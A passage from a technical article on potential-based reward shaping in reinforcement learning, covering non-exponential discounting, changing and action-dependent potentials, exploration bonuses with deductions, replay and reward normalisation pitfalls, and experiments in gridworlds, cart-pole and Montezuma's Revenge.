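The potential form also depends on γ being the same between any two consecutive steps. Psychologists often describe people as discounting *hyperbolically* instead, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. To make each potential cancel, the shaping reward would need a factor of 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third, so no single shaping discount works for every step.

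A factor that changes with time restores the telescoping sum for an agent that plans at the start and keeps to its plan, but hyperbolic agents may not keep to theirs. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits are worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead. The agent counts time from zero again at each decision, so a factor tied to the step number no longer matches its discount weights.

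Skalse and Abate define shaping for such agents as a change of reward that lowers all the values in a state by Φ(s). They consider *naïve* agents, which plan as if they will keep to their plans, and *sophisticated* agents, which take their future changes of mind into account. For both types, they prove that a suitable reward exists for every potential, provided that the task always ends within a fixed number of steps. The designer can compute this reward by working backwards from the end of the task, but there is no simple formula for it like γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Unlike the ordinary shaping reward, it also depends on the transition probabilities.

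Another of their theorems also applies to ordinary discounting. It covers agents that choose better actions with higher probability, in almost every task of bounded length. If two discount functions give different weights to the next step, as two different values of γ do, then for any reward there is a second reward that produces the same behaviour as the original under the first discount function but not under the second. Rewards that are equivalent at γ = 0.99 therefore need not be equivalent at 0.999. The theorem establishes only that such a reward exists, so it does not imply that every mismatched potential changes the policy.

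### When leaving out the discount is harmless

Plain progress rewards, Φ(s') − Φ(s), have the advantage of not requiring γ, which the designer of an environment does not know for future agents. Adding a constant to the potential also changes nothing, as long as the code does not override the potential at terminal states, so 50 − d and −d give identical rewards. The error from omitting γ is bounded, so it is possible to determine when it is harmless.

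For γ_s = 1 and zero terminal potentials, let

M(π) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

be the amount that the mismatch adds to the return of policy π. The best policy of the original task, π*, remains the best if, for every policy π with a lower ordinary return,

V(π*) − V(π) > M(π) − M(π*).

Here V is the ordinary return from the start. The best policy must lead every other policy in task reward by more than that policy gains on it through the mismatch. We only need to check policies that always take the same action in a given state, because the mismatch term is an ordinary reward for a transition and some policy of this type is always optimal.

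A designer rarely knows M for every policy, but can bound how much it differs between policies. The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², … add up to 1, so M(π) is a weighted average of the potentials that the agent passes through, with zeros after the end of the episode. Two such averages can differ by at most the spread between the highest and lowest potential, counting the terminal zero. Leaving out the discount is therefore harmless whenever the best policy's lead is larger than this spread. For other shaping discounts, the lead must exceed the spread times |γ_s − γ| / (1 − γ) to guarantee this. That factor was 9 in the corridor when the agent's γ rose to 0.999.

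In the corridor the lead is 6.11 and the spread is 49 or 50, so the test gives no assurance. Passing it with either potential would take a goal reward of about 82. The test is stricter than necessary, since the exact thresholds are 49 with the potential 50 − d and 17.2 with −d. These thresholds rise steeply with distance. In a corridor of 200 cells, the goal reward would have to exceed 199 with the potential 200 − d and about 838 with −d.

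Shrinking the potential has the same effect as raising the goal reward. With a tenth of either potential, the agent walks to the goal even though the shaping reward omits the discount factor. The last cell's potential is then 4.9 instead of 49, which is less than the 10 for finishing. Walking to the goal earns 10.06, compared with 5 for quitting at the start. However, a smaller potential gives the agent weaker guidance on the way.

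If the code also keeps the terminal potential, as environments with plain progress rewards often do, the boundary term returns. This test then no longer applies, and the agent in Grześ's two-goal example again picks the wrong goal.

These arguments for plain progress rewards apply mainly when one person writes the environment and another chooses γ, or when progress is part of the official score. People who add shaping to their own agent know γ, and if they multiply Φ(s') by it, they don't need any condition on the size of the goal reward.

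## Potentials that depend on history or change during training

Every potential so far has been a fixed function of the state, but designers often want more flexibility, for example to train the potential alongside the agent, reward exploration, or recommend actions instead of states. Bahrpeyma separates shaping rules that change during training from fixed rules whose output varies with the state. Four cases need separate treatment: a potential that changes over time, one that depends on the agent's path, one that depends on the action, and a correct shaping reward that other code alters before the learner uses it.

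### A potential that changes over time

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential can change while the agent learns without affecting the optimal policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) state the rule in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s'. The agent gains γ^t Φ(s_t, t) on arriving in s_t and loses the same amount on leaving, because both terms use the value from the time of arrival. The sum is again the final potential, discounted, minus the starting potential.

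The obvious code breaks this rule. It evaluates the potential of both states on every step, using the potential function as it stands at that moment. Let Φ_t be the function in use on step t. The agent then arrives in s_t with the value Φ_{t−1}(s_t) and leaves with the value Φ_t(s_t), so the return also contains the sum of

γ^t (Φ_{t−1}(s_t) − Φ_t(s_t))

over all the states between the first and the last. The agent profits from every state whose potential falls between its arrival and its departure. Measures of novelty behave in just this way, since visiting a state makes it less novel.

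Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step back. Each cell's novelty potential falls from 1 to 0 when the agent arrives and recovers to 1 while the agent is away. With γ = 0.99, each move between two neighbouring cells earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, because the potential has recovered in the cell ahead but not in the current one. Moving back and forth forever gives a discounted return of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Walking to the goal earns 0.99 on each of the first 49 steps and then the goal reward, for a discounted return of 44.61. The agent would finish only if the goal reward were above 99.

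To fix this, the code can store a cell's potential when the agent enters it and subtract that stored value when the agent leaves. If the starting cell has a stored value of 0, the first move still earns 0.99. Each later move earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, so the discounted total over an endless loop is exactly 0. Walking to the goal is worth 6.11 again. The code can instead freeze the potential during each episode and update it only between episodes, but then the agent receives no signal that it has just visited a cell.

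A potential that changes between episodes still disturbs the learner for a while. Suppose the critic holds the correct values V − Φ_old when the potential changes by D(s) = Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s). On the next step from s to s', the temporal-difference error contains an extra

γD(s') − D(s).

This has the form of a shaping reward for the change itself, and it persists until the critic has learned the new offset. With a table of values, the programmer can avoid it by subtracting D(s) from every entry for a nonterminal state s when the potential changes. A neural network critic has to relearn the offset from data. The disturbance fades if the potential settles, but recurs as long as the potential keeps changing. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the adaptation rate and the learner's stability as unresolved.

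Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values also doesn't hold for changing potentials. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Devlin and Kudenko with proving this. The designer chooses the initial Q-values before training starts, so they can't include new information that a changing potential brings in later.

### A potential that depends on the path

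A *non-Markovian potential* depends on what the agent has done earlier in the episode, such as which rooms it has searched. Let h_t be the history up to step t. When the shaping rewards γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t) are discounted and summed, the intermediate potentials still cancel, because each is added when the agent reaches a history and subtracted when it leaves. If the final potential is zero, the shaped return is the ordinary return minus Φ(h₀), whatever path the agent took.

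This guarantees that ranking policies by their returns gives the correct order, but the learner's values can still be wrong. The correct shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(h), which can differ between two visits to the same state. A learner that observes only s has to store the same value for both visits.

Suppose the corridor has a side room next to the start. The agent can step forward to d = 49, or go through the side room, where it picks up a pass, and reach d = 49 one step later. The pass has no use in the task. The potential is 1 while the agent carries it, 0 otherwise, and 0 at the goal. Going forward returns 6.11 and the detour returns 6.05, with or without shaping. The agent earns a shaping reward of 0.99 for picking up the pass and later loses it, 0.01 per step in the corridor and the rest at the goal.

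A learner that bootstraps and does not observe the pass averages over corridor visits with and without it. If the agent carries the pass on half of these visits, its learned value is V(s) − 0.5 for every cell from d = 49 onwards. At the start, it therefore values forward at 5.62 and the detour at 6.54. It gives the detour full credit for the pass but splits the penalty for losing it between the two routes. The detour looks better by about 0.92 whatever fraction of visits are made with the pass, so more data does not help.

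A learner that waited for the whole return of each episode would record 6.11 and 6.05 and choose correctly. The bootstrapping learner would also choose correctly if its input included one extra bit for the pass. The potential would then be an ordinary function of the enlarged state, so the original theorem would apply.

Adding the relevant history is easy when it is a pass or a list of completed subgoals, but much harder when the potential depends on everything the agent has seen since training began. Forbes and colleagues point out in their longer paper that exploration rewards are often unstable over time, so there is no reason to expect a value function that ignores time to converge.

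#### Exploration bonuses that the agent repays

*Intrinsic motivation* usually refers to general-purpose rewards that encourage exploration, for example by giving larger rewards for states that the agent has rarely visited. Such rewards can distract the agent from its task. For instance, an agent rewarded for unpredictable events can get stuck watching a screen of random images.

Forbes and colleagues give a *boundary condition* under which a potential of any kind preserves the optimal policies of an episodic task. If the episode ends at step N, the shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t. The condition requires that, for every t, the expected value of this sum does not depend on the action at step t. A potential satisfies it if it is zero at the end and independent of the current action, or if both terms depend on the action but their effects cancel.

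They use this freedom to convert existing exploration bonuses. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus on step t is then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1},

which is potential-based shaping with Φ_t = −U_t. The code doesn't need to know U_t, because it only ever pays the bonus F_t. The one thing missing is the right final potential, which the method supplies by changing the last reward. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the final step, when the code deducts them all. Each deduction is larger than the original bonus by a factor of 1/γ for every step in between. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 50-step episode leads to a deduction of 1.64 on the last, and the two cancel in the return.

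The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this assumption, but *empowerment* does not, because it rewards states according to how much influence the agent's future actions will have.

If most bonuses are positive, the final deduction is large, and a learner may at first learn to avoid ending the episode. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the last step, then deducts the adjusted bonuses at the last step. In both versions, the discounted total is zero.

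Forbes and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, the gridworld with a key and a locked door. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and episodes lasted up to 640 steps. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode, with separate counts before and after the agent got the key. They used PPO with a memory layer because the agent saw only part of the grid.

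The bonus can make waiting worthwhile. At α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step in a cell that the agent has entered once adds 0.01 to the return, while delaying the goal by one step reduces the return by at most 0.005. At α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same wait adds 0.0025, and the delay reduces the return by up to 0.01.

The table gives the number of training steps before each agent converged, in millions, followed by the average length of its episodes after that:

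| Training reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95; 35.9 steps | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 steps | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
| Bonus with final deduction | 2.29; 37.1 steps | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| The same, average subtracted | 1.67; 36.4 steps | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |

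The two corrected bonuses have the same guarantee, yet at γ = 0.995 one was the best method and the other was no better than using no bonus. The size of the deductions probably explains much of the difference. In a 640-step episode at γ = 0.995, a bonus from the first step leads to a deduction about 25 times as large. The significance tests in this experiment compare measurements from the end of training, and the 16 parallel processes in a run all trained one agent, so the tests provide little evidence of how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

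The second test was Cliff Walking, a small grid where the shortest path runs along a cliff edge. The reward is −1 for each step, −100 for falling and 100 for reaching the goal. A tabular Q-learner received a bonus from *Random Network Distillation* (RND), which trains one network to match another's outputs and rewards the agent for states where the match is poor. The bonus was deliberately kept large throughout training to make it unhelpful. Over ten runs, neither agents with the ordinary bonus nor those with the plain final deduction learned to reach the goal. Agents with the average subtracted did as well as those without a bonus.

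In a longer version with a grid of 4 by 50 cells, agents using the averaged method earned significantly more than agents with no bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable path. The Q-table in these experiments held one value per position and action, although the bonus depended on the whole training history. The averaged method's success in the small grid shows that a learner can sometimes learn well even when it cannot represent the values exactly, but the theorem does not give the conditions for this.

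#### Repaying sooner

The deduction does not have to wait until the end of the episode. In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues allow the code to deduct each bonus at any later step, or in parts over several steps, as long as it deducts the whole bonus exactly once with the right discount. They prove that every potential-based method that preserves the optimal policies has an equivalent of this form. With a delay of D steps, the reward on a typical step is

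F_t − F_{t−D} / γ^D.

For D = 1, this is the repair of the novelty loop. The agent earns 0.99 on entering a cell, and one step later the code deducts 0.99 / 0.99 = 1. A short delay keeps the deductions small, but the learner can easily discover that the bonus is worth nothing overall. With a long delay, the learner takes longer to discover this, so the bonus has more time to guide exploration.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both extremes in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. With the deduction at the end of the episode, the agent never scored. The deduction grew exponentially with the length of the episode, and the agent's action probabilities became extreme almost immediately. They ran each version only once, but the failure is consistent with the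 arithmetic. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier leads to a deduction about 23,000 times as large.

Shorter delays worked better, and D = 1 worked best of those tested. But over ten runs, agents with this delay scored significantly lower than agents with the ordinary RND bonus. In a game this hard, a bonus that is cancelled after one step seems to encourage too little exploration.

### A potential that depends on the action

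Experts often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on both:

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. The sum still cancels. However, the amount left over from any state onwards is now −Φ(s, a), so the shaped value of an action is

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

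Different actions in one state now have different offsets, so the action with the largest Q' may not be the best one. At the start of the corridor, the true values are 6.11 for forward, 6.05 for stay and 0 for quit. Suppose a designer tries to encourage forward by giving it a potential of 1 in every cell and giving the other actions 0. The shaped values are then 5.11, 6.05 and 0, so an agent that picks the largest one stays where it is instead of moving forward.

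To correct this, the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions, choosing the one with the largest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This restores the value of 6.11 for forward. A wrapper that changes only the reward cannot make this correction, because it has to be made in the code that selects actions.

#### Turning advice into a potential

Even with the correction, designing Φ(s, a) is awkward. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, wanted designers to be able to state their advice as an ordinary reward R†, such as +1 for each recommended action. Their method trains a second value function Φ on the negative of this reward, alongside the agent's main Q-function. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies

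Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s', a')].

Rearranging gives an expected shaping reward of R†(s, a). On each step, the method uses the latest estimates of Φ as a changing, action-dependent potential and follows Devlin and Kudenko's timing rule.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to the opposite corner, and the advice was to move right or down. When the experimenters added this advice directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that earned it reward and became worse at reaching the goal over 100 episodes. With the new method, it learned much faster than it did without advice.

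The second experiment was cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The advice gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. Over the last tenth of training, agents kept the pole up for an average of 5,115 steps out of a possible 10,000 without advice, 9,511 with the advice added directly, and 9,982 with the new method. Each method used its best discount factor, which was 0.4 for the new method. When all three used a discount factor of 0.8, the averages were 5,115, 6,357 and 8,662.

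Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed policy invariance. They add up the shaping rewards starting from the first step of the episode and are left with −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent would need no correction when selecting actions.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The sum from the first step applies only to the agent's first decision. For a decision at step t, the sum has to start at step t, which leaves −Φ_t(s, a), the current estimate. Φ is no longer zero by then, so the agent still needs the correction.

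The claim also conflicts with the method's purpose. If the expected shaping reward equals R† for every action, an agent that has fully learned the shaped task maximises the task reward plus the advice. Adding the advice directly gives the agent the same objective, and that approach failed in the grid. The good results after 100 episodes therefore show how quickly the agent learned, but do not show which policy it would eventually have reached.

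Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a four-cell grid with bad advice that rewarded every move away from the goal with 1. Reaching the goal also gave a reward of 1, and the discount factor was 0.3. Over 50 runs, agents that added the current Φ when selecting actions converged to the shortest path, but agents using the original method did not, even when they explored much more at the beginning.

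The corrected method had a different problem. With good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent without any advice. The update rules show why. Both versions learn with Sarsa, which updates each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the action the agent actually takes next. Let W = Q' + Φ be the corrected value that the agent uses to compare actions. Adding the updates for Q' and Φ, with learning rates α and β, changes W(s, a) on each step by

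α × (the ordinary Sarsa error for W, without shaping) + β × (the error in Φ).

The first part no longer contains the shaping reward. In the second part, the error in Φ starts at −R†, so taking a recommended action at first *lowers* its corrected value. With β = 0.1, the setting for good advice, the first recommended move lowers that value by 0.1. As Φ converges, the second part averages out to zero and only ordinary learning remains. The correction thus removes the lasting influence of the advice but temporarily biases learning against the recommended actions.

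#### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' remedy, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), removes the advice from the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns a separate value function for the advice. It adds the advice values to Q only when it chooses an action, with a weight ξ that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian (2020) gives pseudocode for PIES and sets both value functions to zero in terminal states.

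PIES found the shortest path in the four-cell grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than plain Sarsa there, and the gains were clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole. The best values of C in the four-cell grid were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, while the larger tasks used 100 and 200. The experimenters chose these values by comparing results, but a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has no such basis for choosing.

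The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because once ξ is zero the agent is an ordinary learner, and it will find the optimal policy only if an ordinary learner would do so from that point. Any advice is safe under this argument, but only because the agent eventually stops using it.

In their 2025 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES by fading out the weight on the RND bonus, so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but declined rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered, apparently because they still needed the bonus. They may have done well early because the standard weight was probably too high and the fading passed through better values.

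#### Keeping a bonus that depends on the action

Potential-based methods preserve the optimal policy by giving every action in a state the same total shaping, after any correction. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a bonus can favour a bad action without changing the optimal policy, as long as the best action still has the higher return with the bonus included. Forbes and colleagues use this in *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), which changes a bonus only when it would alter the choice of action.

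The method needs separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, which many agents with exploration bonuses already have. Let V_E and Q_E be the task values of the state and the action under the current policy, V_I the value of future bonuses, and F the bonus for the current step. ADOPS calculates the margin

Ω = (V_E − Q_E) + (V_I − γV_I(s')) − F.

If the action is worse than the current policy for the task (Q_E < V_E), the code lowers the bonus where necessary, just enough to keep the action's combined value below the policy's. If the action is at least as good for the task, the code raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action's combined value at least as high as the policy's.

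At the start of the corridor, an agent that walks to the goal and expects no other bonuses has a task value of 6.11, while quitting is worth 0. If a faulty bonus gives 5 for quitting, the margin is 6.11 − 5 = 1.11, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. Quitting then looks much better than it should, but still worse than walking. If the bonus is 8, the margin is −1.89, and ADOPS cuts the bonus to slightly under 6.11. A potential-based conversion would have to cancel the whole bonus in either case.

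The proof assumes exact values and a learner that never settles on a policy if changing a single action would consistently improve it. In practice the values are estimates, and they are least accurate early in training, when an agent in a game like this has seen almost no task reward. The 2025 experiments therefore include a variant that starts with the unmodified bonus and gradually phases in the full correction by the end.

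In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs for each version, all the ADOPS versions scored significantly higher than PIES and the delayed deductions. They also scored higher on average than the ordinary RND bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for the phased version (p = 0.038). This evidence is modest because it comes from a single game and the comparison included several variants. It suggests that an agent can keep the optimal policy even if later deductions don't fully cancel every bonus.

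### Shaping rewards that other code changes later

A shaping reward that is correct when the environment returns it can be wrong by the time the learner uses it. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers, bootstrapped critics and reward normalisation among the parts of modern training systems that make the guarantees conditional. The effects of replay, normalisation and reward clipping all follow from the same telescoping sum.

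#### Old rewards in a replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past transitions so that the learner can reuse them. If the potential changes during training, the stored shaping rewards come from different potentials and no longer cancel.

For example, suppose an agent moves from cell A to neighbouring cell B when the novelty potential is 0 in A and 1 in B. The snapshot code stores a reward of 0.99. When the agent moves back, the potentials have swapped, so the code stores 0.99 again. In replay, these two transitions form a loop with a discounted shaping return of 99, even if the agent made each move only once.

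Storing the potential on arrival, as in the earlier repair, makes the shaping rewards cancel along the path the agent followed. But a replay learner combines transitions from many paths. It may join an arrival in B from one episode to a departure from B in another, where B had a different stored potential.

Storing only the states and the task reward is safer. The shaping reward is then computed when the learner draws the transition, using the current potential for both states. If the current potential is 1 in A and 0 in B, the move from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, and the move back gives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. The discounted shaping rewards over the endless loop from A sum to −1, which is the correct value, −Φ(A).

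Evaluating both states with one snapshot of the potential is correct here because every transition in the update uses that same snapshot. It was wrong in the live loop, where each step used a different one. The critic still has to adjust each time the potential changes, and if the potential depends on the path, the buffer also has to store the relevant part of the history.

#### Running normalisation

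Training code often rescales rewards to a convenient size for a neural network. Dividing the task reward and the shaping reward by fixed positive numbers is harmless, even if the two numbers differ, because the result is a rescaled task with a rescaled potential.

A running estimate σ_t of the scale changes during training. Dividing by it turns the shaping reward into

γΦ(s') / σ_t − Φ(s) / σ_t,

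which is the snapshot error with the changing potential Φ/σ_t. If σ rises from 1 to 2 between the agent's arrival in the corridor's last cell and its departure, the agent gains 49 on arrival and loses only 24.5 on leaving, before discounting. Later in training, when σ has settled, the error is tiny. A rise from 2.000 to 2.001 leaves about 0.01. The problem is therefore worst in the first episodes, or after a sudden change in the size of the rewards.

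Subtracting a running *average* is more dangerous in tasks that end, because it adds a constant to every step's reward. In the corridor with the potential −d, an agent that walks to the goal receives an average of 1.445 per step, including the goal's reward. Subtracting that amount reduces the return for walking from 56.11 to −0.97, but reduces the return for quitting at the start only from 50 to 48.56, so quitting becomes the better choice. Once the agent quits in every episode, its average reward rises to 50 per step. Subtracting 50 reinforces the mistake, because quitting then returns 0 and walking returns about −1,919. The terminal correction that De Asis and colleagues derived for reward centering prevents this.

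A simpler way to avoid both problems is to normalise the task reward first, then add the shaping reward with a potential of suitable size. Changes in the scale of the task reward may still affect learning, but they no longer interfere with the cancellation.

#### Reward clipping

Some agents clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This cuts down a single large shaping reward but leaves alone the many small ones that should cancel it. The table shows what happens in the corridor if the code clips the sum of the task reward and the shaping reward:

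| Behaviour | −d, unclipped | −d, clipped | 50 − d, unclipped | 50 − d, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 56.11 | 39.50 | 6.11 | 29.33 |
| Walk to the last cell, then quit | 50 | 39.50 | 0 | 29.33 |
| Quit at once | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the potential −d, clipping reduces the reward for every step forward to 1 but leaves the 0.5 for staying unchanged, so the agent does best by never moving. With the potential 50 − d, reaching the goal earns 10 − 49 = −39 on the last step before clipping, and quitting beside it earns −49. Clipping turns both into −1, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the goal.

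The code should clip the task reward before adding the shaping reward, and leave the shaping reward unclipped. The goal is then worth 1 instead of 10, but walking to it still beats quitting and staying by 0.61 under either potential. If the shaping rewards are too large for the network, the designer can multiply the whole potential by a small constant. Exploration bonuses with a final deduction should also be added after clipping, because a clipped deduction can never exceed 1, and an agent that has collected many small bonuses would keep almost all of them.

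## Why correctly shaped agents can still rush, die or loop during training

An agent may quit, die or walk in circles for much of its training even if the shaping code has none of the faults described so far. Policy invariance guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. The agent can still try bad policies while it learns, and some agents never reach an optimal one.

### The same total, paid at different times

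Khabibullaev and Dandekar examine this gap in grids where the agent has to reach a goal, sometimes past lava. Their potential is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. It is also 0 in lava, which ends the episode without any task reward.

Suppose the agent is halfway to the goal, next to lava, in a cell with a potential of −0.5. Stepping into the lava earns 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 immediately. With straight-line distance, the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Turning on the spot or bumping into a wall earns −0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.005.

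In the long run, all three choices earn the same shaping reward. An agent that continues to the goal collects a discounted total of 0.5 on the way, and one that stands still forever collects 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. The choices therefore differ only in task reward, and only the agent that reaches the goal gets any.

Early in training, PPO's advantage estimates do not reflect these totals, because they give little weight to distant steps and rely on the critic for the rest. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a critic that still outputs zero everywhere, standing still appears to be worth 0.005 / (1 − γλ) = 0.08, while stepping into lava appears to be worth 0.5. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its estimate for the cell is 0.5 plus the task reward expected from there, so stepping into lava falls short by the expected task reward. But if the agent has never reached the goal, the expected task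 reward is zero, and even an accurate critic does not discourage it from entering the lava.

The corridor shows how strongly the offset of the potential affects these first estimates. The table assumes correct shaping, the same γ and λ, and a critic at zero:

| Behaviour | −d, first estimate | −d, true value | 50 − d, first estimate | 50 − d, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: walk to the goal | 22.2 | 56.11 | 11.8 | 6.11 |
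| At the start: quit | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| At the start: stay | 8.4 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| In the last cell: enter the goal | 11 | 11 | −39 | −39 |
| In the last cell: quit | 1 | 1 | −49 | −49 |
| In the last cell: stay | 0.2 | 1 | −8.2 | −49 |

With the potential −d, quitting at the start looks more than twice as good as a perfect walk to the goal. With 50 − d, the agent starts in the right direction but has a reason to stop in the last cell before the goal, because the penalty for waiting there is spread over many steps and the estimate counts only part of it. In both cases, reaching the goal has the higher true value. An agent that rushes to quit under −d, or waits beside the goal under 50 − d, may have a critic whose estimates have not yet converged.

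### Deaths in the lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal, and in LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7×7 or 5×5 cells around and ahead of it. They compared a straight-line potential, which ignores obstacles, with one based on the shortest open path, training ten agents per condition for 3 million steps each, 160 runs in total.

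They registered their main comparisons before running the experiments. Most of these concern the average success rate over training, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy. The findings on deaths and loops are exploratory. The LavaCrossing results were:

| Training reward | Average success, 7×7 | Early deaths, 7×7 | Average success, 5×5 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
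| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.225 | 0.44 | 0.187 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.289 | 0.79 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.533 | 0.45 | 0.582 |
| Straight-line, lowered beside lava | 0.47 | 0.563 | – | – |
| Bonus that does not cancel | 0.00 | 0.077 | – | – |

Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

In the registered comparisons, the shortest-path potential did better than the straight-line potential and the task reward alone, with both views (p = 0.007 to 0.0499, corrected for multiple comparisons). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in LavaCrossing. In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, it lowered average success by 0.12 compared with no shaping (p = 0.002), so even a correctly implemented potential can slow learning.

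Early deaths do not predict how well an agent will learn. With the 5×5 view, agents with the shortest-path potential died more than twice as often as unshaped agents, yet they learned far better. Unshaped agents also died often at first (in 61 per cent of episodes during the first 50,000 steps with the larger view), but after about 100,000 steps most of their failures were timeouts. In 88 per cent of those timeouts, the agent had not crossed the lava line. It had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the opening. The shortest-path potential guides agents through that opening.

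The deaths fit the prediction that entering lava looks attractive early in training, but the reward at terminal states cannot fully explain them. Both potentials give a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava at the halfway point, yet with the larger view the straight-line agents died almost twice as often as the shortest-path agents. The straight-line potential also rewards walking directly towards the lava when the opening is elsewhere. No condition changed only the reward for entering lava, so the experiment does not separate the effects of these two rewards.

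Lowering the potential beside lava raises the reward for stepping into it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar subtracted 0.118 from the potential of cells next to lava. The agent loses about that much when it enters such a cell and gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava, so the fatal step earns 0.118 more than before. The change also penalizes approaching the opening, which lies in the same line as the lava. Average success rose by only 0.02 (p = 1.0), and early deaths did not fall.

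All 20 runs with the one-sided progress bonus (last row of the table) failed across the two tasks. These agents died least, but the registered comparisons favoured the straight-line potential in both tasks (p < 0.001 in SimpleCrossing and p = 0.019 in LavaCrossing). The two rewards use the same distances, so the difference comes from whether their sum cancels.

Another registered test checked whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. It compared how many steps successful agents needed after crossing the line, and found no detectable effect of view size. The intervals were wide, so a moderate effect remains possible.

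#### Rewards for breaking things

Early deaths are a general risk of negative potentials. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. They use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress and determines its rewards. They compute the value of each stage from the automaton alone and use the negative of that value as the potential.

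With γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and gives a shaping reward of 0.9 before the agent has the coffee or 1.0 afterwards. A step that makes no progress gives 0.09 before and 0.1 afterwards. Picking up the coffee gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0, which is less than the agent gets for wandering, although every later step gives slightly more.

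Toro Icarte and colleagues themselves point out that the agent is rewarded for breaking decorations. They cannot remove this reward by giving bad endings a lower potential than good ones, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential. To discourage bad endings, a designer must either penalize them in the task reward, which changes the task, or make the potential positive in non-terminal states, which penalizes good endings too.

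Nevertheless, this shaping improved ordinary Q-learning in their two gridworlds. One possible reason is that they started all Q-values at 2. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaped learner behaved like an unshaped one whose values started at 1.1 before the agent got the coffee and 1.0 after. No policy can earn more than 1 in this task, so these starting values were still optimistic enough to encourage exploration but needed less correction. In the multitask experiment with continuous states, where neural networks replaced the table, shaping made every method they tested perform worse. They do not report how often agents ended in bad terminal states, so something else could have caused this.

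### Loops that remain unexplained

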